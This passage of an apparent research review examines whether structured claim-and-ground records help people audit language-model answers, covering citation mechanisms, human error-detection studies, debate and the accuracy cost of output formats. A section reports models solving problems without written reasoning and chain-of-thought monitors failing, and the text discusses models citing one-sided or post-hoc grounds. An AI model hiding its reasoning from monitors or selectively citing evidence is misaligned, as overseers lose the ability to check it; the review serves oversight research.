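Hiding passages from the answering model comes closer to testing whether it used them, but this also works poorly. Abbas and colleagues measured how much less likely the answer became when each passage was removed. On the same scale as the support checkers, this measure scored 0.54 to 0.67 at identifying which claims came from the model's memory. The remaining passages often contain the same fact, and so does the model's memory. If B had used F2, it might still give the same answer with F2 hidden, because it could find the time in a backup log.

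### Why flagging doesn't work yet

Abbas and colleagues' best signal compares the model's certainty about the disputed number with and without the passages. If the passages hardly change it, the model had probably already learned the number. The signal scored between 0.70 and 0.88, depending on the model.

However, a model that can recall a fact doesn't always rely on that memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 of the tested claims, but for 191 of those it still followed the altered passage. It relied on memory for 13.2% of the 220 claims, against 2.9% of the rest. The signal was also weaker when the program had to scan every number in the answer than when it was told which one to check, with the score for Qwen2.5-7B falling from 0.76 to 0.67. Computing the signal requires the model's word-by-word probabilities with and without the passages, which closed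 frontier models don't expose.

Even a fairly good detector will produce mostly false alarms when the fault is uncommon. Take 1,000 claims, 8.2% of them from memory as with Qwen2.5-7B, and an invented detector that catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 25% of the others:

| Origin of claim | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 82 | 57 |
| Passages | 918 | 230 |
| Total | 1,000 | 287 |

Only 57 of the 287 flags, about one in five, are right. The actual detector's best result, on Qwen2.5-14B, was better than this, but at most 45% of its flags there were right.

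Whether that is good enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If failing to flag a claim made from memory is c times as bad as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of flags that are correct is above 1/(1 + c). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which the detector never reached. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold drops to about 17%, and even the invented detector would be worth using, although someone would have to check 287 flags to find 57 faults.

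For a few important claims, an auditor could skip the detector and run the substitution test directly, which takes one new answer per claim. The test only works for claims that contain a replaceable number. About 70% of the answers on ASQA had one, but only 17% and 22% did on the two other question sets Abbas and colleagues tried.

### What happens inside a model when it cites

Researchers can also look for the process that produces a citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a document that gave the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a document about something else. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one place at a time, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between starting a citation and ending the sentence.

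The decision to cite depended heavily on matching names. An early part of the model appears to detect that "Uganda" occurs in both the document and the question, and later parts combined this with other signals. The question was worded identically in both runs, yet changing the model's internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The point at which the model produced the answer was not among those that most affected the citation, although it should have been if the citation depended closely on how the model had found the answer.

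Van Dort and Heuss also showed that they could change the model's citations almost independently of its answers. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% produced more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, with a negligible effect on its answers. Weakening a related set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations but slightly reduced accuracy.

They suggest that the model may generate the citation through a separate process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. This remains a hypothesis, because they didn't map how the model produces the answer and so can't show that the two are separate. The experiment may also have made name-matching look more important than it is. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so comparing names was enough to tell the documents apart. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would be a harder and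 more revealing test. Still, a name-matching process would help explain why four planted words can lead to a citation.

### Reasoning that is not written down

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links this to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in model design. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, also finds that models are becoming harder to oversee. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without written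 working. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take the student about 6 minutes.

A required record of claims and grounds is therefore the model's own report, and it may omit what decided the answer. Forcing the model to depend on its written steps does not always solve this. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates monitoring failures in four open models that needed the written reasoning to reach the answer.

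Training may make the grounds a model cites more faithful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its written reasoning. This made the model's behaviour easier to predict from the reasoning on three safety benchmarks. The paper does not test whether the method makes cited grounds more faithful, but it is more promising than rewarding right answers alone.

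### Verifying the claim anyway

One reply is that a correct ground lets a reader verify the claim, however the claim was produced. A mathematician may guess a theorem a year before finding the proof, and the proof is just as good. The technician discovered the slow clock by checking F2, without knowing why B had named it. The audit by Karim and colleagues gives the reply some support, since answers that passed were more often right even though the audit couldn't tell whether the model had used the cited passages.

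The reply is convincing when the ground settles the claim, as a valid proof does. It is weaker when the ground only makes the claim more likely, because a model defending a finished answer can leave out evidence against it. Suppose the server's logs contain five signs that the update was to blame and two that it wasn't, and B lists only the two. Both may be real, relevant and true, so a reader who checks them will find nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the reader would have to search the logs for evidence B didn't cite.

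Verifying one claim also doesn't show how the model will handle the next. If B habitually concludes that the update was harmless and then finds a fact to support that conclusion, a technician can confirm its grounds in ten cases where the update was harmless and still be misled in an eleventh where it wasn't.

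## Whether people find errors more easily

Researchers who test a layout on human readers measure whether readers like it, whether they trust the answers it presents, and whether they catch more errors with it. Only the last measure shows whether errors have become easier to find, and it has to account for false alarms, because a reader who rejects everything will never miss an error. A layout that does well on one of these measures often does poorly on another.

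### Six layouts with planted errors

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured all three in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They recruited 50 participants from university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to maths, logic and factual problems in six layouts. The pool contained 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every layout. The researchers planted one error in each of 42 solutions to nine of these problems.

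Each participant worked on three problems and saw each one in all six layouts. For one problem, some solutions contained a planted error, and participants had to name the faulty step or say there was none. At the end, they chose the layout they found most helpful overall.

| Layout | Votes | Errors noticed | Errors located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no request for steps | 3 | 96% | 60% (15 of 25) | 12.5% (3 of 24) |
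| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 92% | 95% (21 of 22) | 7.7% (2 of 26) |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0 | 93% | 73% (30 of 41) | 12.5% (13 of 104) |
| A plan, then the solution | 13 | 96% | 57% (12 of 21) | 19.2% (5 of 26) |
| A series of subproblems | 11 | 92% | 90% (19 of 21) | 20.8% (5 of 24) |
| A reusable template, filled in | 7 | 96% | 52% (12 of 23) | 17.4% (4 of 23) |

The other five participants saw no difference. "Errors located" is the share of responses that named the right step, counting only responses that named a step in a faulty solution.

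Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed layouts but detect and locate errors better in plain step-by-step text. The figures support only part of this, since detection hardly differed between the layouts and was marginally worst in plain text. Errors were probably easy to notice in every layout because participants saw six versions of the same problem, so a faulty step would have stood out against the correct ones.

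Plain text had the fewest false alarms, but only three responses separated it from the worst layout. The difference in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance, at least between plain text and the planned layout. However, participants located errors almost as well in the subproblem layout as in plain text, so structure itself wasn't the obstacle. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since only the subproblem and template layouts had errors planted in factual questions.

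The preferences are close too, with the planned layout beating plain text by two votes. The largest group, 16 participants, said the subproblems layout best helped them evaluate a solution critically, yet this was the layout in which participants most often saw errors that weren't there. Asking readers which layout helps them therefore seems a poor way to find out which one does.

Participants said they would rely most on plain text, which averaged 4.04 out of 5, and they were least inclined to verify the planned layout before using it.

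None of the six layouts required a named ground for each claim, so the study is evidence about structure in general rather than claim-and-ground formats. The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps, which leaves little for a layout to organize. Named grounds might still be useful, because participants agreed poorly when asked which step introduced an important supporting fact or rule. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A format with grounds would at least show every reader which fact the model gave as support for each claim.

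### Highlighted grounds

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) came much closer to testing named grounds in *HoT* ("Highlighted Chain of Thought"). The model marks the key facts in a question and then the places in its answer that use them. Software shows each fact and its uses in the same colour, so a reader can quickly see where a number came from.

The researchers took 120 answers to maths and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a second version of each by removing the marks and keeping the wording. They had 63 students judge ten answers each, with at most two minutes per answer. Each student saw only one of the two versions.

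| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 55% | 72% |

Highlights made the students faster and more likely to accept answers. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. Results varied a lot between students, so these figures are rough, but accepting more wrong answers is the outcome an auditor should worry about most.

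Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights can still improve a reader's overall accuracy. By their figures, this happens when more than about 75% of the answers are right. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, highlights would reduce the reader's mistakes from 21.8 to 18.5, but increase the number of wrong answers the reader accepts from 2.8 to 4.5. That trade-off may suit someone checking homework but not someone looking for the rare dangerous error.

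One explanation is that the colours show where a step's information came from, and readers mistake this for evidence that the step is correct. In the earlier example with pens, the model incorrectly wrote that 36 minus 5 leaves 32. The 5 is in the question and is relevant to the step, so a highlight would correctly mark it as the ground, and a hurried reader might then accept the step without redoing the subtraction.

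### Citations, trust and behaviour

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people asked a website their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others were taken at random from earlier questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones.

Participants who checked the citations reported lower trust. Checking may have exposed bad citations, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check its citations. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants chose whether to check.

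More detailed grounds can lower trust. *PaperTrail*, by Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), presents an interface that splits a model's answer and its source papers into claims. It matches the answer's claims to evidence and shows which have no support and which findings the answer left out. The comparison interface had ordinary citations that opened the source text.

Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA used each interface to edit a model's draft of about 300 words on Mars exploration. Their trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations, but they edited the draft about as much with either interface. Similarity to the original, where 1 means no edits, was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations, a difference that could easily be chance.

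So participants became more sceptical but, at least by this measure, did not act on it. The measure is crude because it counts a corrected figure the same as a change of style, and nobody counted the errors participants removed. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable, and some found it cluttered. They were supposed to finish each draft in about 20 minutes, so learning a new interface may have left less time for editing.

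The kind of support matters as well as the amount. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, a model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. Sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on the wrong answers.

### The effort of checking

A named ground can expose an error only if the reader opens it and recognizes what is wrong. The number of bad grounds a reader finds is therefore

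bad grounds found = bad grounds in the record × share opened × share recognized

Suppose a record has 40 claims, four of which cite passages that don't support them, and a reader has 20 minutes to check it. If finding and reading each passage takes two minutes, the reader can check ten, and on average one of those will be a bad citation. If a click opens the exact passage and reading it takes 30 seconds, the reader can check all 40. A reader who recognizes a bad citation three times out of four would find 0.75 of them on average in the first case and three in the second.

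People often open evidence when it is a click away. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which participants could click to open two passages beside each claim. 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. However, the participants had come to judge claims and had little else to do, so someone reading a report at work may click less.

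*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking a model's answers: the full source document, a tool that retrieves relevant passages from it, and a model's explanation of whether the source supports the answer. Participants worked faster with the passages than with the full document and judged about as well. The explanation also made them fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate, a problem that long answers could make worse.

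The passage and the explanation both save readers effort, but only the passage leaves the judgement to them. The explanation gives a verdict, which is easier to accept than to test. The highlights in HoT contain no verdict, but they take no effort to look at and seem to have had a similar effect to the explanation. Saving effort therefore helps when it leads readers to the evidence, but can do harm if they stop reading as a result.

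Easy access to a ground's source also doesn't help readers find an error in the source itself. In the server example, a reader who followed a link to agent B's log line would see the same wrong time and would have no link to the clock.

### Tools for exploring an argument

Interactive displays may help people check reasoning better than printed layouts do. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested three interactive displays on 125 people who had to check mathematical reasoning. The displays presented the solution as step-by-step text, a program or a graph. Participants did better with the interactive versions than with plain text. They were also somewhat faster, taking 58 seconds with the graph and 60 with the other two, compared with 65 with plain text.

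Interactivity may explain why this seems to conflict with the study by Lim and colleagues, where plain text did well. One of the successful displays kept the step-by-step text but made it interactive, so the benefit may come from being able to work through a solution piece by piece. Lim and colleagues tested only fixed text and acknowledge that an interactive setting might give different results.

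The diagnostic tool by Chen and colleagues is meant for much longer reasoning. It draws links between steps and colours suspected errors red. Sixteen people from a range of disciplines used it on two faulty solutions, then rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct.

One participant, a mathematics student, checked a 97-step solution by starting from the final answer and following the red links back to a subtraction in which the model had failed to borrow from the thousands. Another traced a wrong answer about baseball to a step that gave a statistic as uncertain. Later steps repeated the statistic as fact, although the model had found no new evidence for it. A reader who saw only the last of these steps would have had no reason to doubt the statistic.

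These cases show how links can help, but not how often they do. Chen and colleagues write that the tool works better than plain text, but no participant did the tasks with plain text, and the study reports ratings instead of the number of errors found. Some participants had trouble with the display. When a step had many dependants, the lines crossed so often that one person couldn't tell which steps they joined. Another said that after the tool had located an error, finding its cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

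The tool raises many false flags, but readers don't have to check all of them separately. About 44% arose because the tool misjudged an early step and then flagged the steps that depended on it. A reader who follows the links back can dismiss the whole group by checking that one step.

The evidence for GroundWork, the interface that displays arguments in Toulmin's parts, is even weaker. Vink and colleagues interviewed a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist for about an hour each and walked them through the system. The researchers had no comparison condition and didn't measure whether anyone found errors. The four experts recognized Toulmin's parts from their own work and liked being able to question one claim or one piece of evidence at a time.

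They also described how two pieces of evidence can support the same claim but deserve very different weight, which the parts leave out. The lawyer looks at how recent a ruling is and which court made it, and a supreme court outweighs any number of lower ones. The immunologist discounts papers that haven't passed peer review. Neither judgement can be inferred from a link labelled "supports", so a reader who counts the links could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

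The data analyst worried instead about losing the step of sorting documents by hand, because sorting was how this analyst came to understand them. A system that delivers the finished structure removes that step. If the analyst is right, a ready-made record could leave readers less able to notice what it omits.

### Judging between opposing sides

Readers can also get help from an opponent with a reason to find the flaws. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debates were much like Khan and colleagues' story debates, with verified quotations and a judge who couldn't read the story, but the debaters were people. In the comparison condition, the judge questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

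Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with one expert, even though the single experts showed them more of the story, an average of 5.8% of the text against 3.5% in the debates. The most common reason for judges' mistakes with a single expert was that they couldn't get a dishonest expert to reveal the key evidence, which happened in 52% of those cases.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and seldom responded to its opponent's points.

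A later study did find an advantage with AI debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about 121 factual claims on COVID-19, citing sources that the researchers supplied. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged each claim before and after either a debate or a conversation with one adviser, who was again wrong half the time. The table shows how often they were right:

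| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate made both the mainstream and the sceptical judges about seven percentage points more accurate. A single adviser made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptical judges somewhat more accurate. For the sceptical judges, the difference between debate and a single adviser could be due to chance.

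In 140 sessions, a judge began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, with citations. The judge gave up the right answer in about half of these sessions, so the citations didn't protect judges well against one-sided evidence. Judges weren't simply following the adviser, though, since they changed their minds more often, in about 75% of cases, when they had been wrong and the adviser was right.

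The judges in each experiment saw quotations or citations in both conditions, so the results can't show how much the evidence itself helped. The improvement came from having a second side. In the server example, agent B left out evidence against the update, and agent A could supply it as long as A keeps arguing the opposite case.

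## What the format costs in accuracy, fluency and computing

A format that helps readers find errors can also lead the model to make more of them. Format cost is the accuracy or quality a model reaches with free-form reasoning minus what it reaches in the required format. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right in free-form prose and 85 in a claim-and-ground format, the format cost is five percentage points. A reader who catches 40% of the 10 errors in the prose misses six. The model makes 15 errors in the claim-and-ground format, so the reader has to catch 60% of them to miss only six.

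### Where the cost can come from

The format instructions may cause some of the loss in performance, because a model that has to keep track of field names, brackets and quotation marks may do less of the reasoning needed to solve the problem. Masking, in which software blocks every token that would break the layout, can add to the loss because it sometimes stops the model from continuing with the word it would otherwise have chosen. A layout with many fields also makes the output longer, so the model may hit its length limit before it reaches an answer.

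The length limit can greatly affect accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that Qwen3-8B got 92.0% of a set of school maths problems right with a limit of 512 tokens, but 51.6% of the same problems with 256. When Verma later compared prose with JSON, the model at first scored only 27.2% in prose. The length limit caused this low score, not the format, because the model's thinking mode was still on and its long reasoning had run into the limit.

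*Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the current concern that requiring a format makes models less accurate. On school maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in ordinary text and 87.0% when asked for JSON with no specified fields, but 23.4% when the prompt also specified the fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 74.7% to 49.3% when the prompt specified the fields.

Some of this loss probably came from syntax errors and the order of the output rather than weaker reasoning ability. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to these problems had syntax that a program couldn't read, and scores improved when a second prompt repaired it. On a word puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON, put the answer before the reasoning every time, so the model answered without reasoning first. On some classification tasks the format helped,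 perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

### The request for a format

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and the typesetting language LaTeX on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The table shows average accuracy in free-form text and the change in percentage points with a format. The first six models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

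| Model | Free-form | Format requested | Requested, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
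| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All the open-weight models lost accuracy, and most of the loss appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a format. Across 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and layout, 39 showed a statistically clear effect. The request alone produced the effect in 36 of those, and the other three showed it only with masking. However, masking roughly doubled the loss for both OLMo models.

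Masking raised the share of answers with a valid layout from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free-form answers were 61.5% accurate.

The three newer closed models (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) lost almost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points on the logic puzzles, where the layout seems to have kept its deductions in order. But masking for layouts other than JSON greatly reduced its accuracy. On maths in XML it fell by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its developer had trained it for JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other layouts.

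Scoring errors can also make a format seem to reduce accuracy more than it does. At first, a program compared the maths answers with the correct ones, and it often failed to recognize a right answer inside markup. When a model compared them instead, the average loss on maths fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

### Evidence that masking matters more

Verma reached the opposite conclusion with three open-weight models on 200 school maths problems:

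| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON requested, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON raised the scores of two of the models, and masking then lowered scores by 1.2 to 25.3 points. Only Llama ended up below its free-form score.

Qwen3-8B is in both studies. Asking for JSON raised its score by 4.2 points on school maths and lowered it by 9.1 points on the competition maths that Lee and colleagues used. The prompts also differed, but the most likely reason is the difficulty of the problems, since the model can apparently handle the formatting as well as the maths when the problems are easy.

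The effect of masking also depends on how a model was trained. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that masking often helped base models, which have had no training in following instructions, but frequently hurt instruction-trained models on text-generation tasks. Because the effect varies, a developer has to measure it on the model and layout in question rather than rely on a single figure.

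Masking mainly helps a model produce output in a valid format. Verma also tested calls to software functions, where a model must pick a function and fill in its inputs. Masking raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls that were in a valid format from 84.5% to 100%, but raised the share that were correct only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama and a Mistral model already wrote valid calls every time, and masking left their accuracy at about 55%.

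### Long schemas and the room to fill them

The layouts in these studies were simple, usually with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used a much more detailed one, with a JSON schema (the specification of the required fields) of 1,774 characters. The model had to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list the known and unknown values, describe a strategy and its pitfalls, and check the answer by another method. For every step, it had to give a description, a calculation, the values used, a result and a check.

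The format might have hurt simply because the instructions were long and demanding. To test this, Fan wrote a prose control, a prompt of similar detail that asked for the same content under plain headings. The table shows accuracy on 100 hard competition problems, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Short free-form prompt | Prose control | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
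| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On this evidence, the extra content lowered Haiku's score by 8 points and the JSON layout lowered it by another 28. On easy school maths, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

However, most of Haiku's loss came from running out of space. The output limit was 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers hit it, compared with none of its free-form answers. Fan then raised the limit:

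| Output limit for the long schema | Haiku's accuracy | Answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 52.5% | 49% |
| 4,096 tokens | 81.7% | 9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 84.0% | 2% |

The highest limit removed 87% of the loss, leaving a gap of 4.7 points to free-form reasoning. It also put Haiku's JSON score above its prose control score. So the 28-point gap between the prose control and JSON mostly reflects the space the fields take up, and much less the difficulty of reasoning inside them.

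That explanation fails for GPT-4o-mini, because none of its answers hit the limit and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan argues that keeping to the schema competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, and that weaker models have less to spare. This is illustrated by Haiku and Sonnet, whose free-form scores are almost identical, but on the problems both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

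Sonnet is less reliably immune than the table suggests. In a later rerun, it scored 60% and 63% with the long schema, about 30 points lower than before, while its scores in the other conditions did not change. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider was running the model. That may be right, but anyone using the long schema at the time would have seen the same drop without changing anything themselves.

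A stronger model may also lose accuracy in JSON when the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 problems from an American maths competition in free-form text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free-form text and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). With extended thinking, its JSON accuracy rose to 94.7%.

### Why the results for Haiku differ

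Lee and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in any format, and Fan found that it lost 36 points. They were measuring different things. The first study's JSON had only the two fields for reasoning and answer, and allowed 8,192 tokens. When Fan tried a schema with the same two fields, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% in free-form text in that batch. The schemas in between and at the top of the scale gave these results:

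| Model | Free-form | Two fields | Separate steps | Long schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

A claim-and-ground format is closer to the long schema than to the two-field wrapper, since it repeats several required fields for every claim. The long schema has a field for the values each step uses, which is nearly a premise link, but it also requires fields an auditor doesn't need, such as an estimate of the problem's difficulty. A claim-and-ground format without such fields might affect accuracy about as much as the layout with separate steps, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 12 points but didn't lower Haiku's.

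The best-known finding of no effect also concerns a two-field layout and comes from *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Yuan and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute that arose when Will Kurt repeated the 2024 tests with better-matched prompts and found that structure improved the results. They held the prompts as constant as they could, varied the format and the instructions separately, and tested whether either changed GPT-4o's answers. They report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 cases.

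Those 48 cases are 24 comparisons (eight tasks in each of three data formats, JSON, XML and YAML), each judged by two thresholds for statistical significance. Format had a detectable effect in three of the 24, and one of these was an improvement. "No effect" means that the test didn't detect one. For example, JSON raised accuracy from 25% to 33% on questions about running computer systems, but this counted as no effect. For smaller models, 7 of 24 cases showed an effect.

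This result is compatible with the others. In Fan's test, GPT-4o also did slightly better with two fields than in free-form text, but it lost 14 points with the long schema.

*Prove What You Can* (2026) comes closest to testing a layout with grounds. In it, models from 2025 and 2026 solve logic problems in a layout where each derivation names the earlier ones that support it. Each entry opens with a field for free-text reasoning. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. The step-by-step answers also used a format, but with only two fields. These results are encouraging, but logic problems suit such a layout unusually well.

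### Writing quality

Formatting requirements also make prose worse. Lee and colleagues had models complete 500 writing tasks, once in free-form text and once in LaTeX, and used GPT-5.2 to score the results. Because the markup itself might have lowered the LaTeX scores, they also had GPT-5.2 score the text with the markup removed. The table shows the free-form score out of 100 and the change in points. In the last column, the model wrote free-form text first and converted it in a second pass.

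| Model | Free-form | LaTeX | LaTeX, markup removed | Converted afterwards, markup removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7 | −6.8 | −7.8 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.5 | −13.7 | −10.1 | −2.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.4 | −6.8 | −5.6 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.7 | −4.8 | −4.0 | −0.5 |

Removing the markup recovered about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's loss and little of the other models' losses, so the writing itself was worse. The score covers overall quality and doesn't measure fluency separately. Thinking before writing didn't help. With the markup removed, Qwen3-32B lost 9.4 points when it thought first and 7.8 when it didn't.

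Nobody tested prose that a model had to write as separate claims, and it would probably read worse than anything that was tested. But the model could write an ordinary answer and supply the claims and grounds beside it, so a reader wouldn't have to start with them.

A format can also make answers more alike. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models made free choices, such as naming a tree. When they replied in a data format instead of prose, the average unpredictability of their answers fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six models showed a clear change individually, all towards the most common answer. If reasoning narrows in the same way, agents that share a format will agree slightly more often simply because of the format.

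### Computing

Masking takes little extra computing. Verma measured a slowdown by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 with current software, whereas developers used to expect a factor of two or more.

The effect on length varies. Fan recorded how many tokens GPT-4o-mini wrote for the hard maths problems:

| Method | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form text | 752 | 60% |
| JSON mode, no required fields | 436 | 51% |
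| Long schema | 852 | 34% |
| Forced function call | 328 | 10% |

The long schema used 13% more tokens and gave much worse answers. The forced function call used the fewest tokens because the model skipped the reasoning and sent only an answer. The tokens saved by a short structured answer may therefore not be worth the lost accuracy. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, 71% of structured answers were shorter than the free-form ones. Among the answers that the format shortened most, over 40% of those that had been right in free-form text became wrong. Some would have changed anyway, because the models sampled each answer with some randomness.

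The procedures around a format can require far more computing than the format itself. The evidence templates for coding agents roughly doubled the number of steps, though accuracy also rose. Structured deliberation between four agents used 62 times as many tokens as a single agent.

### Reasoning first and formatting later

The main remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary prose and convert the result into the format afterwards. Tam and colleagues found that this conversion barely changed accuracy.

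Lee and colleagues tested two versions on the open-weight models. In the first, the model answered in prose and then converted its answer to the format in a second pass. Compared with answering and formatting at once, this clearly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens. In the second, the model thought in a hidden scratchpad before writing one formatted answer. This improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

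Fan put both phases into a single response:

| Model | Free-form | Long schema while reasoning | Reason first, then format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

By these figures, the delay recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. But the gain comes partly from a shorter schema, since the one for the second phase dropped the list of known values, the strategy and the checks. Haiku scored 86.0% with the similar layout of separate steps and no delay, which suggests that most of its gain came from the shorter schema. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% with that layout, so the delay does seem to have helped it.

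The remedy's drawback for an auditor is that the record becomes an account written after the reasoning has ended. Other agents see each ground only after the model has reached its conclusion, so the grounds may be post-rationalisations.

Neither study shows how often this happens, because both scored final answers and didn't compare the formatted steps with the reasoning before them. The second pass may do more than copy. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B's converted answers scored 7 points higher on average than the free-form answers it was converting. Either the second pass changed some answers, or it clearly stated answers that the scoring program had missed in the prose.

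Keeping the original reasoning beside the record would let an auditor compare the two. A full comparison would mean reading the long prose that the format was supposed to replace, but spot-checking a few important claims might be enough.

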